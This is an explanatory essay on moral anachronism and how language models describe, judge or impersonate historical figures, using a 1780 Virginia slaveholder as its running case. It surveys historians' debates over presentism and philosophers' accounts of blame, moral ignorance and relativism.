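# Moral anachronism when language models judge historical people and events

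## What does it mean to judge the past by today's standards?

Presentism is the interpretation or judgement of the past through present-day ideas and values, and historians use the word for several distinct practices. Moral anachronism, the part that concerns right and wrong, means judging people of the past by moral norms that did not hold in their time, or attributing those norms to them. Historians disagree about whether presentism is always a fault, and philosophers disagree about how far the customs of an era excuse the people who lived in it. Both disputes now arise in everyday use of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask the models about slaveholders, conquerors and old customs, and any verdict they give depends on somebody's norms. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who test in *Chronologic* how well models represent the English-speaking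 world between 1831 and 1930, point out that students who ask a model to speak for the past cannot easily check whether its answer is accurate or a caricature.

### One planter, five questions

Someone might ask a chatbot whether a Virginia planter who held people in slavery in 1780 was a bad man. That question combines at least five others: whether holding people in slavery was wrong, whether this man is to blame for doing it, whether anyone should admire him, what his contemporaries thought of what he did, and what he would have said in his own defense.

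Judging that an act was wrong does not settle whether the person who did it is to blame. In a January 1773 letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, the Virginia politician thanked a Quaker correspondent for a book against the slave trade. Henry called slavery an "Abominable Practice", but admitted that he owned people he had bought himself. He put this down to the "general inconvenience of living without them" and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." Henry agreed with present opinion that slavery was wrong. He also called his own conduct culpable, so it is hard to defend him on grounds of moral ignorance, which is ignorance that an act is wrong rather than ignorance of some fact about it. Another planter might have a better excuse, but whether growing up among slaveholders can ever excuse anyone is a question for theories of excuse.

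Admiring a person is another separate judgment. Robert Pleasants, who received Henry's letter, came from a family that owned more than 220 people by 1771, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Robert Pleasants (1723–1801)*. As executor of his father's and half-brother's wills, he distributed enslaved people among his relatives. During the Revolutionary War he also illegally freed some of his father's slaves and settled them on land he owned, for which the local authorities eventually fined him. In November 1782, once the law allowed it, he recorded a deed freeing seventy-eight people. In 1780, then, he was legally a Virginia planter who held people in slavery. Many readers will admire him anyway, and they can do so without condemning slavery any less.

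The model gives its own judgement when it answers the questions about wrongness, blame and admiration. When it says what the planter's contemporaries thought, it is describing their views, and the accuracy of that description doesn't depend on what anyone now believes about slavery. When it says what the planter would have said for himself, it is impersonating him. A model may properly use different norms for each of these tasks. It can, without contradiction, condemn slavery when a user wants a verdict and voice a planter's defence of it when the user wants a character.

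OpenAI has put something like this separation into its *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, models should generally answer moral questions by giving context, including laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. But if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should state clearly that it is wrong. In role-play, the model should comply "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". These are OpenAI's intentions, and its models may behave otherwise. A rule about whether slavery should be legal also doesn't settle how to judge a particular slaveholder, since someone can be certain that slavery is wrong and still be unsure how much to blame him.

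Answers go wrong when a model confuses describing the past, judging it, and impersonating someone from it. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong and the model replies only that it was legal at the time, it hasn't answered the moral question. If the model is playing a planter who suddenly denounces himself in the vocabulary of a modern textbook, it has inserted its own judgment into the role. A planter's guilt isn't necessarily anachronistic, though. Patrick Henry condemned his own slaveholding in the terms of his day, calling slavery inconsistent with the Bible and "destructive to Liberty".

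### Whose norms in 1780?

The historian Erin Bartram (2020) argues in *Don't We Have To Judge People By The Standards Of Their Time?* that no society has a "standard" view of anything, even a culturally and religiously homogeneous one. On this view, people who say a slaveholding planter should be judged "by the standards of his time" assume a single set of standards that did not exist. Bartram also separates two claims that the phrase tends to blur. American slaveholders were products of their time, in that the law affirmed their right to own people, but it does not follow that they "didn't know any different". She thinks we should moderate our judgement of people who could not have known better. But she argues that enslaved people, free Black people and some white people all held that American slavery was wrong, and that many of the white Americans who disagreed knew of the objection.

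Documents from around 1780 support her. In November 1779, a group of men enslaved in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, petitioned the state government for their freedom. In the text, available in the National Park Service's *1779 Petition to the New Hampshire Government*, they ask where their masters' authority over them could come from and find no source for it in Christianity, the laws or nature. They then answer the defence that people still offer for the planter: "Is their authority assumed from Custom? if so, Let that Custom be abolished". The legislature took up the petition in April 1780 and eventually dismissed it as ill-timed in the middle of a war.

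Plantation slavery was far more entrenched in Virginia than in New Hampshire, and the evidence here for enslaved Virginians is thinner and comes partly through their owners. Edmund Ruffin Jr.'s *Petition to the Virginia House of Delegates* of November 1777 sought compensation for a man named Dick, who had died in jail after trying to join the forces of the royal governor, Lord Dunmore. Dunmore had promised freedom to people enslaved by Patriots if they joined him, and six men had escaped from Ruffin's plantation. Their escape is better evidence of what they wanted than of their moral views, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in Virginia accepted slavery. Ruffin's request shows that he regarded Dick's death as a loss for which the state owed him money.

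Quakers were the best-organised white opponents of slavery, but even they disagreed among themselves. Henry wrote in his letter that some of them disagreed with abolition or were "lukewarm" about it. In 1784 the Virginia Yearly Meeting, their governing assembly, declared that it would expel slaveholders who refused to free people. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, several of Pleasants's relatives left the Society of Friends rather than comply. Planters differed too, at least in conscience. Henry and Ruffin both claimed ownership of human beings, but only Henry left a letter calling it an evil.

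For this reason, any description of a period norm has to specify who held it. A period norm is what a particular group at the time of the act held to be right or wrong about it, such as "Virginia Quakers active in the Yearly Meeting in 1780" rather than "people in 1780". A present norm likewise has to be tied to a particular group today. Underwood and colleagues observe that asking for a "Victorian" perspective tends to produce stilted references to propriety, although people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people do in 2026. Each question in their test therefore comes with a description of who is supposed to be answering. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. For a nationalist Indian historian of 1922, the right answer is that Indians themselves played the leading part. One of the wrong answers is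 an authentic passage from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. It is wrong because it expresses a different group's view.

Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on published writing leans towards the experience of elites. The same must be true of what a model can learn about 1780 from print, and careful labelling does not remove this bias. Planters left far more text than the people they enslaved, so a model that bases "the view of the time" on the amount of surviving text will tend to reproduce the planters' view.

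### Moral, factual and stylistic anachronism

An answer about the planter can also contain a factual anachronism, such as the claim that he could simply have signed a deed in 1780 and freed everyone he held. A 1748 law banned general manumission (the freeing of slaves by their owners), and Quakers were still petitioning for its repeal in November 1780. Private manumission without government approval became lawful only in May 1782, with the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to Authorize the Manumission of Slaves*. The mistake matters morally because it makes the planter's choice look easier than it was. Correcting it does not clear him, though, since Pleasants broke the law and took the fine.

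*Concept Incongruence* (2025) tested language models for factual anachronism by having them play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and asking questions such as who was president of the United States in a given year. The characters should not know about events after their deaths. The test concerns dates and names, so a model could pass it and still give a character twenty-first-century morals.

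Stylistic anachronism is a matter of language. Underwood and colleagues found that when recent models write dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, they often put in "thees and thous" where they do not belong. The same words would be wrong for the planter, since Henry wrote "I thank you for it" even to a Quaker. Simply telling a model to write "as if" from the past did not produce convincing results in the experiments reported in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025).

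An answer commits a moral anachronism if it says that the planter's neighbours shunned him for owning people. Even if its dates are right, it attributes to Virginia's planters a norm that they did not hold. By Henry's account, many people, including clergymen, ridiculed the Quakers for opposing slavery. Attributing the same condemnation to the Portsmouth petitioners would not be anachronistic, because they wrote it down. Their petition also weakens the common complaint that condemning the planter means judging the past by today's standards. Someone who condemns him on the ground that freedom is an inherent human right is using a norm that enslaved men put to a legislature in his lifetime. The complaint has more force where nobody at the time is known to have objected to a practice, but such cases are harder to find than the phrase "standards of the time" suggests.

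### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, so that it predicts a little better. Nobody writes the resulting patterns by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on enough nineteenth-century English Romantic poetry to recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them.

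Available measurements suggest that most of the text is recent. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that 92% of the pages in C4, a widely used web collection, dated from 2011 to 2019, based on when the Internet Archive first recorded a million randomly sampled addresses. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that documents from the previous five years dominated two other large collections, RedPajama and OSCAR. Both studies describe collections older than today's leading models. They also dated the documents or web pages without examining the norms expressed in them, and a page that went online in 2015 may contain a sermon from 1780. Still, a model trained mainly on recent pages will learn about the planter mostly from text by people who already condemn him.

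The next stage, post-training, teaches the model how to converse and what to favour or avoid. Developers can use it to try to instil rules like OpenAI's. Present-day norms can therefore enter a model through both the initial training text and post-training, and an answer does not show which of them produced it. Some researchers avoid both routes as far as they can by building period-trained models, whose initial training text all predates a chosen year.

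The user supplies the prompt, the text that the model continues or answers. The same weights may yield a present norm for "Was he a bad man?" and a period norm for "Answer as a Virginia planter in 1780." The program then usually samples the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "Most Virginia planters in 1780 thought slavery was" a model gives "necessary" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" a probability of 0.3. Over a hundred runs, "wrong" would turn up about thirty times. Researchers have to ask many times, because someone who asks once and gets "wrong" might conclude that the model misdescribes the period, while someone who asks once and gets "necessary" might conclude the opposite.

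With some models they can skip the sampling and read off the probability of a sentence they have chosen themselves. For a sentence of n tokens it is a product:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model's probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it, including the prompt. Because every extra token normally shrinks the product, researchers often compare the average logarithm per token instead. For example, one could compare a planter's defence of slavery with a Quaker's attack on it, to see which the model rates as more probable after a prompt that names the speaker. Underwood and colleagues use this method alongside free generation, in which the model writes its own answer, and they stress that the two measure different things. Free generation shows that a model can produce at least one suitable answer,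 while sentence probabilities can show whether it reflects the patterns that governed writing in the period. However, sentence probabilities are hard to use with closed commercial models, and wording can affect them more than content does. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance at picking out the authentic period passage, because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability. A low probability for the planter's defence might therefore reflect its morals or only its eighteenth-century prose.

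This leaves open which norms a given model uses when it judges, describes or impersonates people of the past, and what its answers show about its grasp of moral change. A model that calls the planter's conduct wrong may have learned how opinion on slavery shifted, including who argued for the change and who resisted it, or it may have learned only the verdict that recent texts agree on. Either model would give much the same answer to a question about slavery.

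## Why do historians disagree about presentism?

Historians apply the word "presentism" to at least four practices. A historian may choose a topic because of a present concern, such as studying slavery because racism is still a political issue. She may tell history as a story of progress towards the present. She may describe past people with concepts that came later, or judge them morally by present values. These practices often occur together. For example, someone who calls the philosopher David Hume a racist is using a later word and also judging him. But a historian can attack one practice while relying on another, and the two sides in the dispute are often talking about different practices.

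*In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage, 2023) lists five meanings that historians give the word: history told as a story of progress, the idea that historians can only ever see the past from the present, the use of current categories to interpret the past, the drift of students and scholars towards recent history, and a theory that modern people live in an "omnipresent present". None of these is moral judgement of the dead, so Armitage's defence of presentism is mostly not a defence of what a chatbot does when it judges a slaveholder.

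### The quarrel over the popes

The dispute about moral judgement is older than the word "presentism", which Armitage traces to 1916. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and Cambridge professor, wrote a history of the papacy, which Lord Acton, a Catholic historian and a Liberal, reviewed critically. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), letters they exchanged that April, the two argued over whether historians should hold popes to a fixed moral standard.

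Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied that the popes from Innocent III onwards had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. He could have understood a historian who thought the heretics deserved persecution, but he was baffled that Creighton wrote as if "the torture-chamber and the stake" had never existed. He also rejected what he took to be Creighton's rule, that historians should presume in favour of popes and kings. He argued that any presumption should run against the powerful, because "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", and because historians have to hold rulers responsible where the law did not.

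Acton's standard was fixed, but he didn't think it was modern. "The moral code, in its main lines, is not new", he wrote in the rules for historians that he drew up for Creighton. Christians had professed it for centuries before the Inquisition, so a pope could hardly claim that he lived too early to know right from wrong. On this view, Acton was accusing the popes of breaking their own rules. But in the same notes he told historians to judge things by whether they promote the authority of conscience, and a few lines later he wrote that the "notion and analysis of Conscience" was scarcely older than 1700. By his own dating, he was judging thirteenth-century popes partly by an idea they did not have.

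Creighton answered that he agreed with Acton's principles but wanted more room for the circumstances of each case, and was "hopelessly tempted to admit degrees of criminality". Wrongdoing on behalf of an institution "does not cease to be wrongdoing", he wrote, but it is not quite the same as wrongdoing for oneself. He pointed out that England had once hanged sheep-stealers because people thought the crime called for severity. He argued that those who sincerely thought heresy a crime had likewise made "an intellectual mistake" and had not necessarily committed a moral crime.

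The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how much to blame the persecutors, and less about whether persecution was wrong. Brian Young (2018), in *‘A dreary record of wickedness’*, sides with Creighton, whose paragraph on sheep-stealing he wants in every teaching manual for historians. Young also thinks that Creighton was conciliatory in tone but gave no ground on interpretation. That isn't quite right, because even Creighton's leniency depended on what the man knew, and he admitted that he had been too easy on Sixtus IV, the pope who approved the Spanish Inquisition: "I think he knew better."

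### Should historians judge at all?

Herbert Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, attacked historians who sided with Protestants and Whigs (the English party that championed Parliament against the Crown) and described the past as progress toward modern liberty. Butterfield argued that Luther, like Calvin and the popes, wanted a society under one true religion, and that toleration came later, often as a stopgap, when people had to find some way of living together. A historian who praises Luther as a champion of religious liberty therefore credits him with a goal he would have rejected. Moral anachronism flatters Luther in this case, although people usually worry that it is unfair to the dead.

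Butterfield went further and denied that historians should make judgements of value at all. He wrote that the historian's "role is to describe", and he saw "little point in blaming either Luther or the Popes" for an assumption about religion and society that almost all religious people shared. His rule against value judgements doesn't follow from his case against the Whigs, because someone can accept everything he wrote about Luther's aims and still think that burning heretics was wrong. Butterfield also broke this rule in the same chapter, where he described the religious wars as bringing "disasters which are too terrible to contemplate".

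The philosopher Isaiah Berlin took nearly the opposite view in his 1954 lecture *Historical Inevitability*. He attacked theories that vast impersonal forces determine what people do. He argued that if such a theory were true, nobody could properly blame Napoleon for his policies, because Napoleon could not have chosen others. As Alexander Maar explains in *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin’s Philosophy of History*, Berlin assumed that historians need to make moral judgements as well as chronicle events, so determinism would force them to revise much of their language. Berlin's argument defends the possibility of blame, but historians can't use it to work out how much blame a particular slaveholder deserves.

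The British historian E. H. Carr disagreed with Berlin for years. A bibliography at Wolfson College, Oxford, credits him with "History and Morals", an unsigned article on the lecture in *The Times Literary Supplement* of December 1954, and the two men were still exchanging letters in *The Listener* in 1961. In *What Is History?*, published that year, Carr argued that historians should not pass judgement on the individual slave-owner but could condemn a slave-owning society. Yet he was a presentist in another sense. Armitage quotes him as holding that people can understand the past "only through the eyes of the present". Carr saw no conflict between this view and declining to judge individuals.

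### Hunt, Sweet and the argument of 2022

Lynn Hunt's *Against Presentism* (2002), a column she wrote as president of the American Historical Association, objects to interpreting the past in present terms and to the shift of interest towards recent history. She worries about moral judgement mainly because of its effect on the people who judge. At its worst, she writes, presentism encourages "a kind of moral complacency and self-congratulation" in people who learn that the Greeks had slavery and that Hume was a racist.

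Hunt's example is a class on the philosopher Hegel, who believed that truth is revealed as history progresses. Her students begin by looking down on his racist remarks about Africa. Then they notice that Hegel looked down on earlier people too, and that later generations will be able to look down on them in the same way. Hunt objects to complacency, but a complacent judgement can still be correct, and she does not conclude that Hegel's remarks were acceptable for their time. She also rejects "an entirely relativist point of view" and credits present concerns with uncovering parts of the past that historians had missed.

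James Sweet, a later president of the same association, combined several complaints in his August 2022 column *Is History History?* He objected to history written through the prism of "contemporary social justice issues" and thought it often "ignores the values and mores of people in their own times" (reproduced in Miscellany Central, 2022). The first complaint is largely about which topics historians choose and the second is about whether they understand the people they study, so a historian could be guilty of only one. Sweet soon apologised, in a statement that David Labaree (2022) reprints in *Commentary on James Sweet’s Essay about Historical Presentism*. He regretted giving the impression that questions arising from "absence, grief, memory, and resilience" matter less than those asked from positions of power, but he did not withdraw his methodological objection to "teleological presentism".

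His critics answered different parts of the column. Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022) argues that Sweet misread Hunt as warning against letting presentism into the profession at all, when she was describing a problem historians can't escape because they write for present-day readers about things those readers care about. David Bell, in a reply that Bunk republished, gave an example of what a present concern can contribute. Many French revolutionaries were viscerally hostile to the Catholic Church. The historian Claire Cage studied this hostility through the history of sexuality and found that educated French people had come to see celibacy as unhealthy and corrupting. This helps to explain the odd demand that former priests prove their loyalty by marrying. It is a good example of letting the present suggest questions, but Cage did not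 need to condemn the revolutionaries or the priests.

Much the same is true of Armitage's defence of presentism. He wants historians to admit that present concerns shape their choice of subject, and to use their knowledge of the past to show that present arrangements were never inevitable. He doesn't defend the Whig story of progress. He accepts that historians have to translate old ideas into terms their readers understand, but thinks they must do so with great care.

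Donald Bloxham defends moral judgement in *History and Morality* (2020). In a review, Daniel Woolf (2020) quotes the book's final sentence, which says that one "cannot disengage the moral faculties in the study of history" and should not aspire to. Woolf suspects that philosophers would see two separate claims here, that historians cannot avoid judging and that they should not try to. Historians may be unable to avoid judging, since even their choice of verbs carries a judgement, and still have good reason to restrain themselves. In the book's third part, *Justifying Judgement on Things Past*, Bloxham sets out to justify some of the "apparently presentist" judgements that historians already make, though he does not think the modern West is superior to past societies in every respect.

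Bennett Gilbert writes in *The Same World for All of Us* that Bloxham treats historical context as one of the causes of an action, and argues from this that historians should hold past actors responsible and not blame their cultures. Carr advises almost the opposite. Bloxham's argument leaves open how responsible a past actor was, because upbringing can be one cause of what a person did and still excuse him to some degree.

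### When contemporaries objected

People who defend historical figures by "the standards of the time" often mean that a practice was so common that nobody could have been expected to question it. Crooked Timber's *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* (2023) rejects this claim about slavery: "There was no time in modern history when slavery was generally accepted." The post points out that even John Locke, an enslaver himself, used anti-slavery rhetoric, and that most of the enslavers who signed the Declaration of Independence failed to free people even in their wills. Acton had made the same kind of argument against Creighton, maintaining that the demand for religious uniformity did not prevail until the twelfth century and had opponents even then.

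Some of this evidence is better than the rest. Locke was objecting to absolute monarchs who treated free white Britons like slaves, and he could have done so while approving of slavery for Africans. The enslaved men in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, who asked their legislature in 1779 to abolish slavery are much stronger witnesses. Trevor Burnard (2023) also describes an "enormous proliferation of usable sources" on the lives and thoughts of enslaved people, which makes it harder to mistake the slaveholders' opinion for everyone's.

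Still, the fact that someone objected does not show that a particular planter had heard the objection, though Patrick Henry's letter shows that he had. Victims also do not always object to the practice itself. Butterfield's Protestants were persecuted by Catholics but agreed with them that society should not tolerate heresy, so their protests are poor evidence that anyone thought persecution wrong in general. The Portsmouth petitioners, however, did attack slavery itself.

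A deeper difficulty is that contemporaries also objected to things that people now admire. Butterfield notes that Catherine de' Medici was willing to tolerate a religious minority when even some advocates of toleration still regarded persecution as the religious ideal. If contemporaries' objections were enough to condemn someone, we would have to condemn her for tolerating Protestants. Most people today side with the petitioners against the planters, and with toleration against persecution, because they think those causes were right, which is a present-day moral judgement even when somebody in the past made it too.

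So the argument from dissent can rebut the excuse that nobody knew any better, but it can't settle how to judge someone. Although Young sympathises with Creighton, he uses the argument in roughly this way. He grants that contemporaries readily criticised the racial attitudes of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes and the American politician John C. Calhoun, and he counts this against both men, but he still thinks that guilt comes in degrees.

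### Explaining and judging

Opponents of presentism have a better argument when they say that judging people in the past can hinder understanding them than when they excuse those people. Someone who has already decided that the planter was a monster may never ask what he thought he was doing. The usual reply is that explaining an act and judging it are separate tasks. Armitage points out that a historian can reconstruct the reasoning of people who committed genocide without approving of what they did. Young, who dislikes moralising history, agrees that "to comprehend is not necessarily to forgive".

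The reply seems logically right, since an account of how inheritance, debt and law led a man to hold people in slavery neither condemns nor acquits him. Explanation and judgement are harder to separate in practice. If Bloxham is right that historians can't switch off their moral faculties, the wording of an explanation will carry some judgement. Few readers will take "he owned forty slaves" the same way as "he held forty people in slavery", though both report the same fact.

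It also isn't clear that suspending judgement makes a description more accurate. Acton's indignation made him insist on discussing the tribunals and the burnings at the stake, which Creighton's kinder account of the popes had passed over. But the Whig historians' approval of Luther led them to misreport what he wanted. Hunt is right that feeling superior to the dead can end curiosity too early, but so can being charitable to them. Historians corrected both accounts by going back to the sources.

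### What would they want said about the planter?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Virginia planter of 1780 was a bad man. Acton would want a plain yes. He would also want the planter's letters, because he advised historians to "let a man criminate himself", as Henry did in his letter to Robert Pleasants. Creighton would also call the slaveholding wrong, but he would ask whether the planter knew it was wrong, as Henry did, before judging how guilty he was.

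Butterfield would give no verdict. He would describe the law, the planter's circumstances and the assumptions the planter shared with his neighbours, in enough detail to make a simple verdict look inadequate. Sweet's column suggests that he would also want the answer to describe the values of 1780 and how they were changing, with examples such as the manumission law of 1782. Armitage would welcome a question prompted by present concerns, as long as the answer reconstructed the planter's reasons in terms the planter would have recognised.

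Carr would condemn Virginia's slave society and say little against the planter. Berlin and Bloxham would probably object that the planter made choices and that an answer should describe him as responsible for them. Bloxham would also expect the answer to discuss the people the planter enslaved, since a notice of Bloxham's book at Historiografija.hr lists "the impact of those actors' deeds" among the things historians have a responsibility to portray. Hunt could accept a severe verdict as long as it didn't encourage the user to feel superior.

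A chatbot could meet most of these demands by saying that slavery was wrong, reporting what planters, Quakers and enslaved people each thought of it, and not judging how much this planter was to blame until it had some evidence of what the planter knew. That would not satisfy Butterfield, who wanted no moral verdicts, or Carr, who wanted none on individuals. But both men were setting rules for writing history. A user who asks a chatbot for a moral opinion has not asked for a work of history, so a chatbot that refuses to give an opinion needs a different reason from theirs.

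## Can people be blamed for what their era accepted?

Creighton would have asked what the planter knew before deciding how guilty he was. The answer matters only if not knowing right from wrong can excuse someone, and philosophers disagree about whether it can. They also disagree about what people mean when they defend a slaveholder by saying that he lived in a different time. The speaker might mean that slavery wasn't wrong in 1780, that it was wrong but the planter isn't to blame, or that he deserves admiration anyway.

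### What "it was a different time" might mean

In *It was a Different Time*, Archer and Matheson examine this defence using the case of Winston Churchill, whom the British public voted the greatest Briton in a 2002 television poll. They hold that he played a pivotal role in causing the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 1.5 and 3 million people, by ordering India to keep exporting food. They quote the historian Andrew Roberts, who says that Churchill was a racist when almost everybody else was too, and that it is unfair to judge him by today's morals. Archer and Matheson assume that people who argue this way are sincere and accept the facts. They then look for the version of the argument that fits what its defenders say and is most likely to be right.

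One version is Temporal Moral Relativism, the view that whether an act was wrong depends on the moral standards dominant at the time. If the standards of 1943 permitted what Churchill did, then he did not act wrongly. But the Bengalis who starved did not share those standards, so the relativist has to mean the standards of Britain, or perhaps only of the English ruling class. It is doubtful that even those standards permitted what he did, because the Viceroy of India at the time called his attitude to the famine "negligent, hostile and contemptuous". The planter raises the same problem, since a relativist who goes by the opinion of Virginia's landowners will probably judge slavery differently from one who goes by the opinion of the people they enslaved.

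Relativism of this kind also rules out judgments that people want to make, such as condemning a torturer whose society approved of torture or praising those who fought the accepted morality of their day. It implies that if planters' opinion was dominant in Virginia, Patrick Henry was mistaken when he called slavery abominable.

Archer and Matheson put more weight on a dilemma about fairness. People who use the defence usually complain that it is unfair to judge the dead by today's standards. Unfairness is a moral matter, and the people making the complaint are alive now. By the relativist's own theory, then, their complaint is true only if today's dominant standards count such judgements as unfair. Yet many who complain think they are resisting a widespread moral trend. The relativist can drop the word "unfair", but then she is no longer giving the argument that Roberts and others give. If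 she keeps it, a change in present opinion could make the complaint false.

A relativist might respond that it is unfair to blame Churchill for not doing more than his own time required. Archer and Matheson reply that this is a claim about blame and does not depend on relativism about right and wrong. This is part of why they reject Temporal Moral Relativism. They also find it odd to suppose that people arguing over a statue are really arguing about what makes moral statements true.

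Blame Relativism is the view that an act can be wrong in every period, but whether the person who did it is blameworthy depends partly on the moral thinking around him. Someone who presses a button with no way of knowing that it will set off a bomb isn't to blame for the explosion. An eighteenth-century teacher who hit his pupils, and had no reasonable way of knowing that this was wrong, arguably has the same kind of excuse. The name is a little misleading, because the requirement for blame can stay the same throughout history. People are to blame only if they could have known better, though fewer people could have in some periods than in others.

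This view implies that Churchill's racist beliefs and actions were wrong, but that he isn't to blame for them because his social class thought the same way. It explains why blaming him would be unfair, and it still lets Roberts call him a racist. Archer and Matheson nevertheless find it inadequate. Excusing someone is not a reason to put up a statue of him. The excuse also fits Churchill poorly, since he led the country and had more influence than most people over what it thought. The same objection would apply to a planter who sat in Virginia's legislature. And people who defend Churchill usually want to weigh his wrongs against his achievements, but a theory of blame provides no way to do that.

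Archer and Matheson prefer Ideals Relativism, which is about admiration. An ideal here is a model of excellent conduct, often in a particular role. Every society may want its teachers to be committed to educating their students, but one that values hierarchy and discipline will have a different ideal teacher from one that values equality and creativity. Archer and Matheson hold that it is fitting to admire someone from the past who embodied an ideal of their own culture, if that ideal overlaps enough with one of ours. Nobody willing to cause a famine could count as a heroic leader in Britain today, but they suggest that in the 1940s disregard for the lives of colonial subjects may have been compatible with the British ideal of heroic leadership. Someone who admires Churchill on this basis can still say that he acted wrongly and was to blame.

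They think this is the best reading of the defence, but they don't accept the defence. They think the two ideals are too far apart for people to go on celebrating Churchill. They also warn that this reading works only if the ideals of his time really were different, and wide admiration doesn't prove that they were, since Hitler and Stalin also had many admirers.

### Williams, Fricker and judging from a distance

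The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some past societies are too remote for moral judgement. Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, explains his view before rejecting it. Williams called a moral outlook a "real option" for a group if its members could live by it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. Nobody now can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with their outlooks is only what Williams called "notional". He thought it inappropriate to call the people who held such outlooks good or bad, right or wrong. He compared judging them to imagining oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of the injustices.

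Williams passes no judgement on the samurai at all, not even that he acted rightly by his own standards. As Archer and Matheson point out, this differs from the usual defence of Churchill, because people who offer that defence think we can judge the past but call it unfair to do so.

Fricker objects that Williams's test, which lets us judge an outlook only if we could adopt it, rules out judgements that he allowed. He was willing to judge the Victorians, but she argues that nobody today could sincerely come to believe that women should not vote, or to feel ashamed of showing their ankles. He also allowed judgement between any two living cultures, but she doubts that a group of Western liberals could authentically take up the outlook of a Yemeni village. More fundamentally, she sees no reason why our ability to adopt an outlook should affect whether we may judge it. Williams made an exception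 that let people call remote societies unjust, and Fricker thinks that once he allowed this, he had no good reason to forbid other moral words.

Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an "outlook", and argues that Fricker's criticisms are "not insurmountable". The dispute may make little difference to the planter's case. On Gray's account, Williams allows moral assessment of the recent past. Whether 1780 counts as recent is debatable, but Henry argued from liberty and the Bible, as people still do. Even if 1780 is too distant, Williams's exception would let someone call Virginia's slave society unjust.

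Fricker suspects that Williams was really bothered by blaming people across great distances, and she thinks he was right to be. So she makes blame relative to the period, but not wrongness. Her example is a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it, didn't deceive himself, and thought it was right. Fricker says caning was wrong, but he isn't to blame, because the routine moral thinking of his day approved of it. She rules out blame when an act is due to "a structurally caused inability to form the requisite moral thought", where "structurally" means, roughly, by someone's historical or cultural position. A brutish schoolmaster today who can't see what everyone around him sees has no such excuse. Neither does a schoolmaster of the earlier time who saw that caning was brutal and did it anyway, although pressure from his job might reduce or even remove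 the blame.

She adds a milder criticism, "moral-epistemic disappointment", for people who kept to routine thinking while others were beginning to see further. It is directed at the individual and what he did, but it stops short of blame. That seems a natural response to an ordinary Virginia planter in 1780, when Quakers nearby were freeing enslaved people and his friends were laughing at the Quakers for it.

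Fricker later described her test in a way that may be stricter. Facing History's *Moral Luck and Dilemmas of Judgment* quotes a 2013 BBC Magazine article in which she said people should be judged by "the best standards that were available to them at the time". The best standards available in Virginia condemned slavery, even though planters routinely accepted it. If it is enough that those standards were available, a planter who knew a Quaker abolitionist looks blameworthy. But Fricker also said that it is unfair to blame people for failing to be moral pioneers, so by "available" she may mean more than that someone nearby was making the argument. Evidence of contemporary dissent matters to her theory because it bears on which standards were available. Neither version helps Henry, who already thought slavery was wrong.

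### Rosen's case that moral ignorance excuses

Gideon Rosen has given the best-known argument that moral ignorance can excuse people completely. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), he starts from what he calls the crucial distinction between whether an act is wrong and whether its agent is morally responsible for it. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he defends the claim that moral ignorance works the same way as ignorance of ordinary facts.

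Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, lays out Rosen's argument in order to attack it. Suppose Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking through no fault of her own that it is sugar. She isn't to blame for poisoning him. Rosen generalises from such cases that people who act wrongly from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which requires that they neglected precautions such as asking questions, taking notes or stopping to think. But they may have neglected those precautions out of ignorance too, in which case the same condition applies to that earlier failure. So they are to blame only if, at some point in the chain, they did something while fully believing that they should not. Rosen calls this clear-eyed akrasia, where akrasia means acting against one's own judgement.

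Rosen illustrates the chain with a surgeon who orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type. She didn't know the patient's type because she forgot to double-check the chart, and when she forgot, she wasn't aware that she should be checking. If she knew that she tended to forget charts, she should have asked someone to remind her. If she had no reason to expect the lapse, she isn't to blame under Rosen's theory.

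Rosen's example is a slaveholder in an ancient society. Armies there took slaves in battle, and people saw slavery as a misfortune that could in principle happen to anyone, so the man can accept it without holding false beliefs about the people he owns. He thinks about morality as much as most people do, and he ignores no arguments against keeping slaves because nobody around him suggests it is wrong. Rosen concludes that the man does wrong but is blameless.

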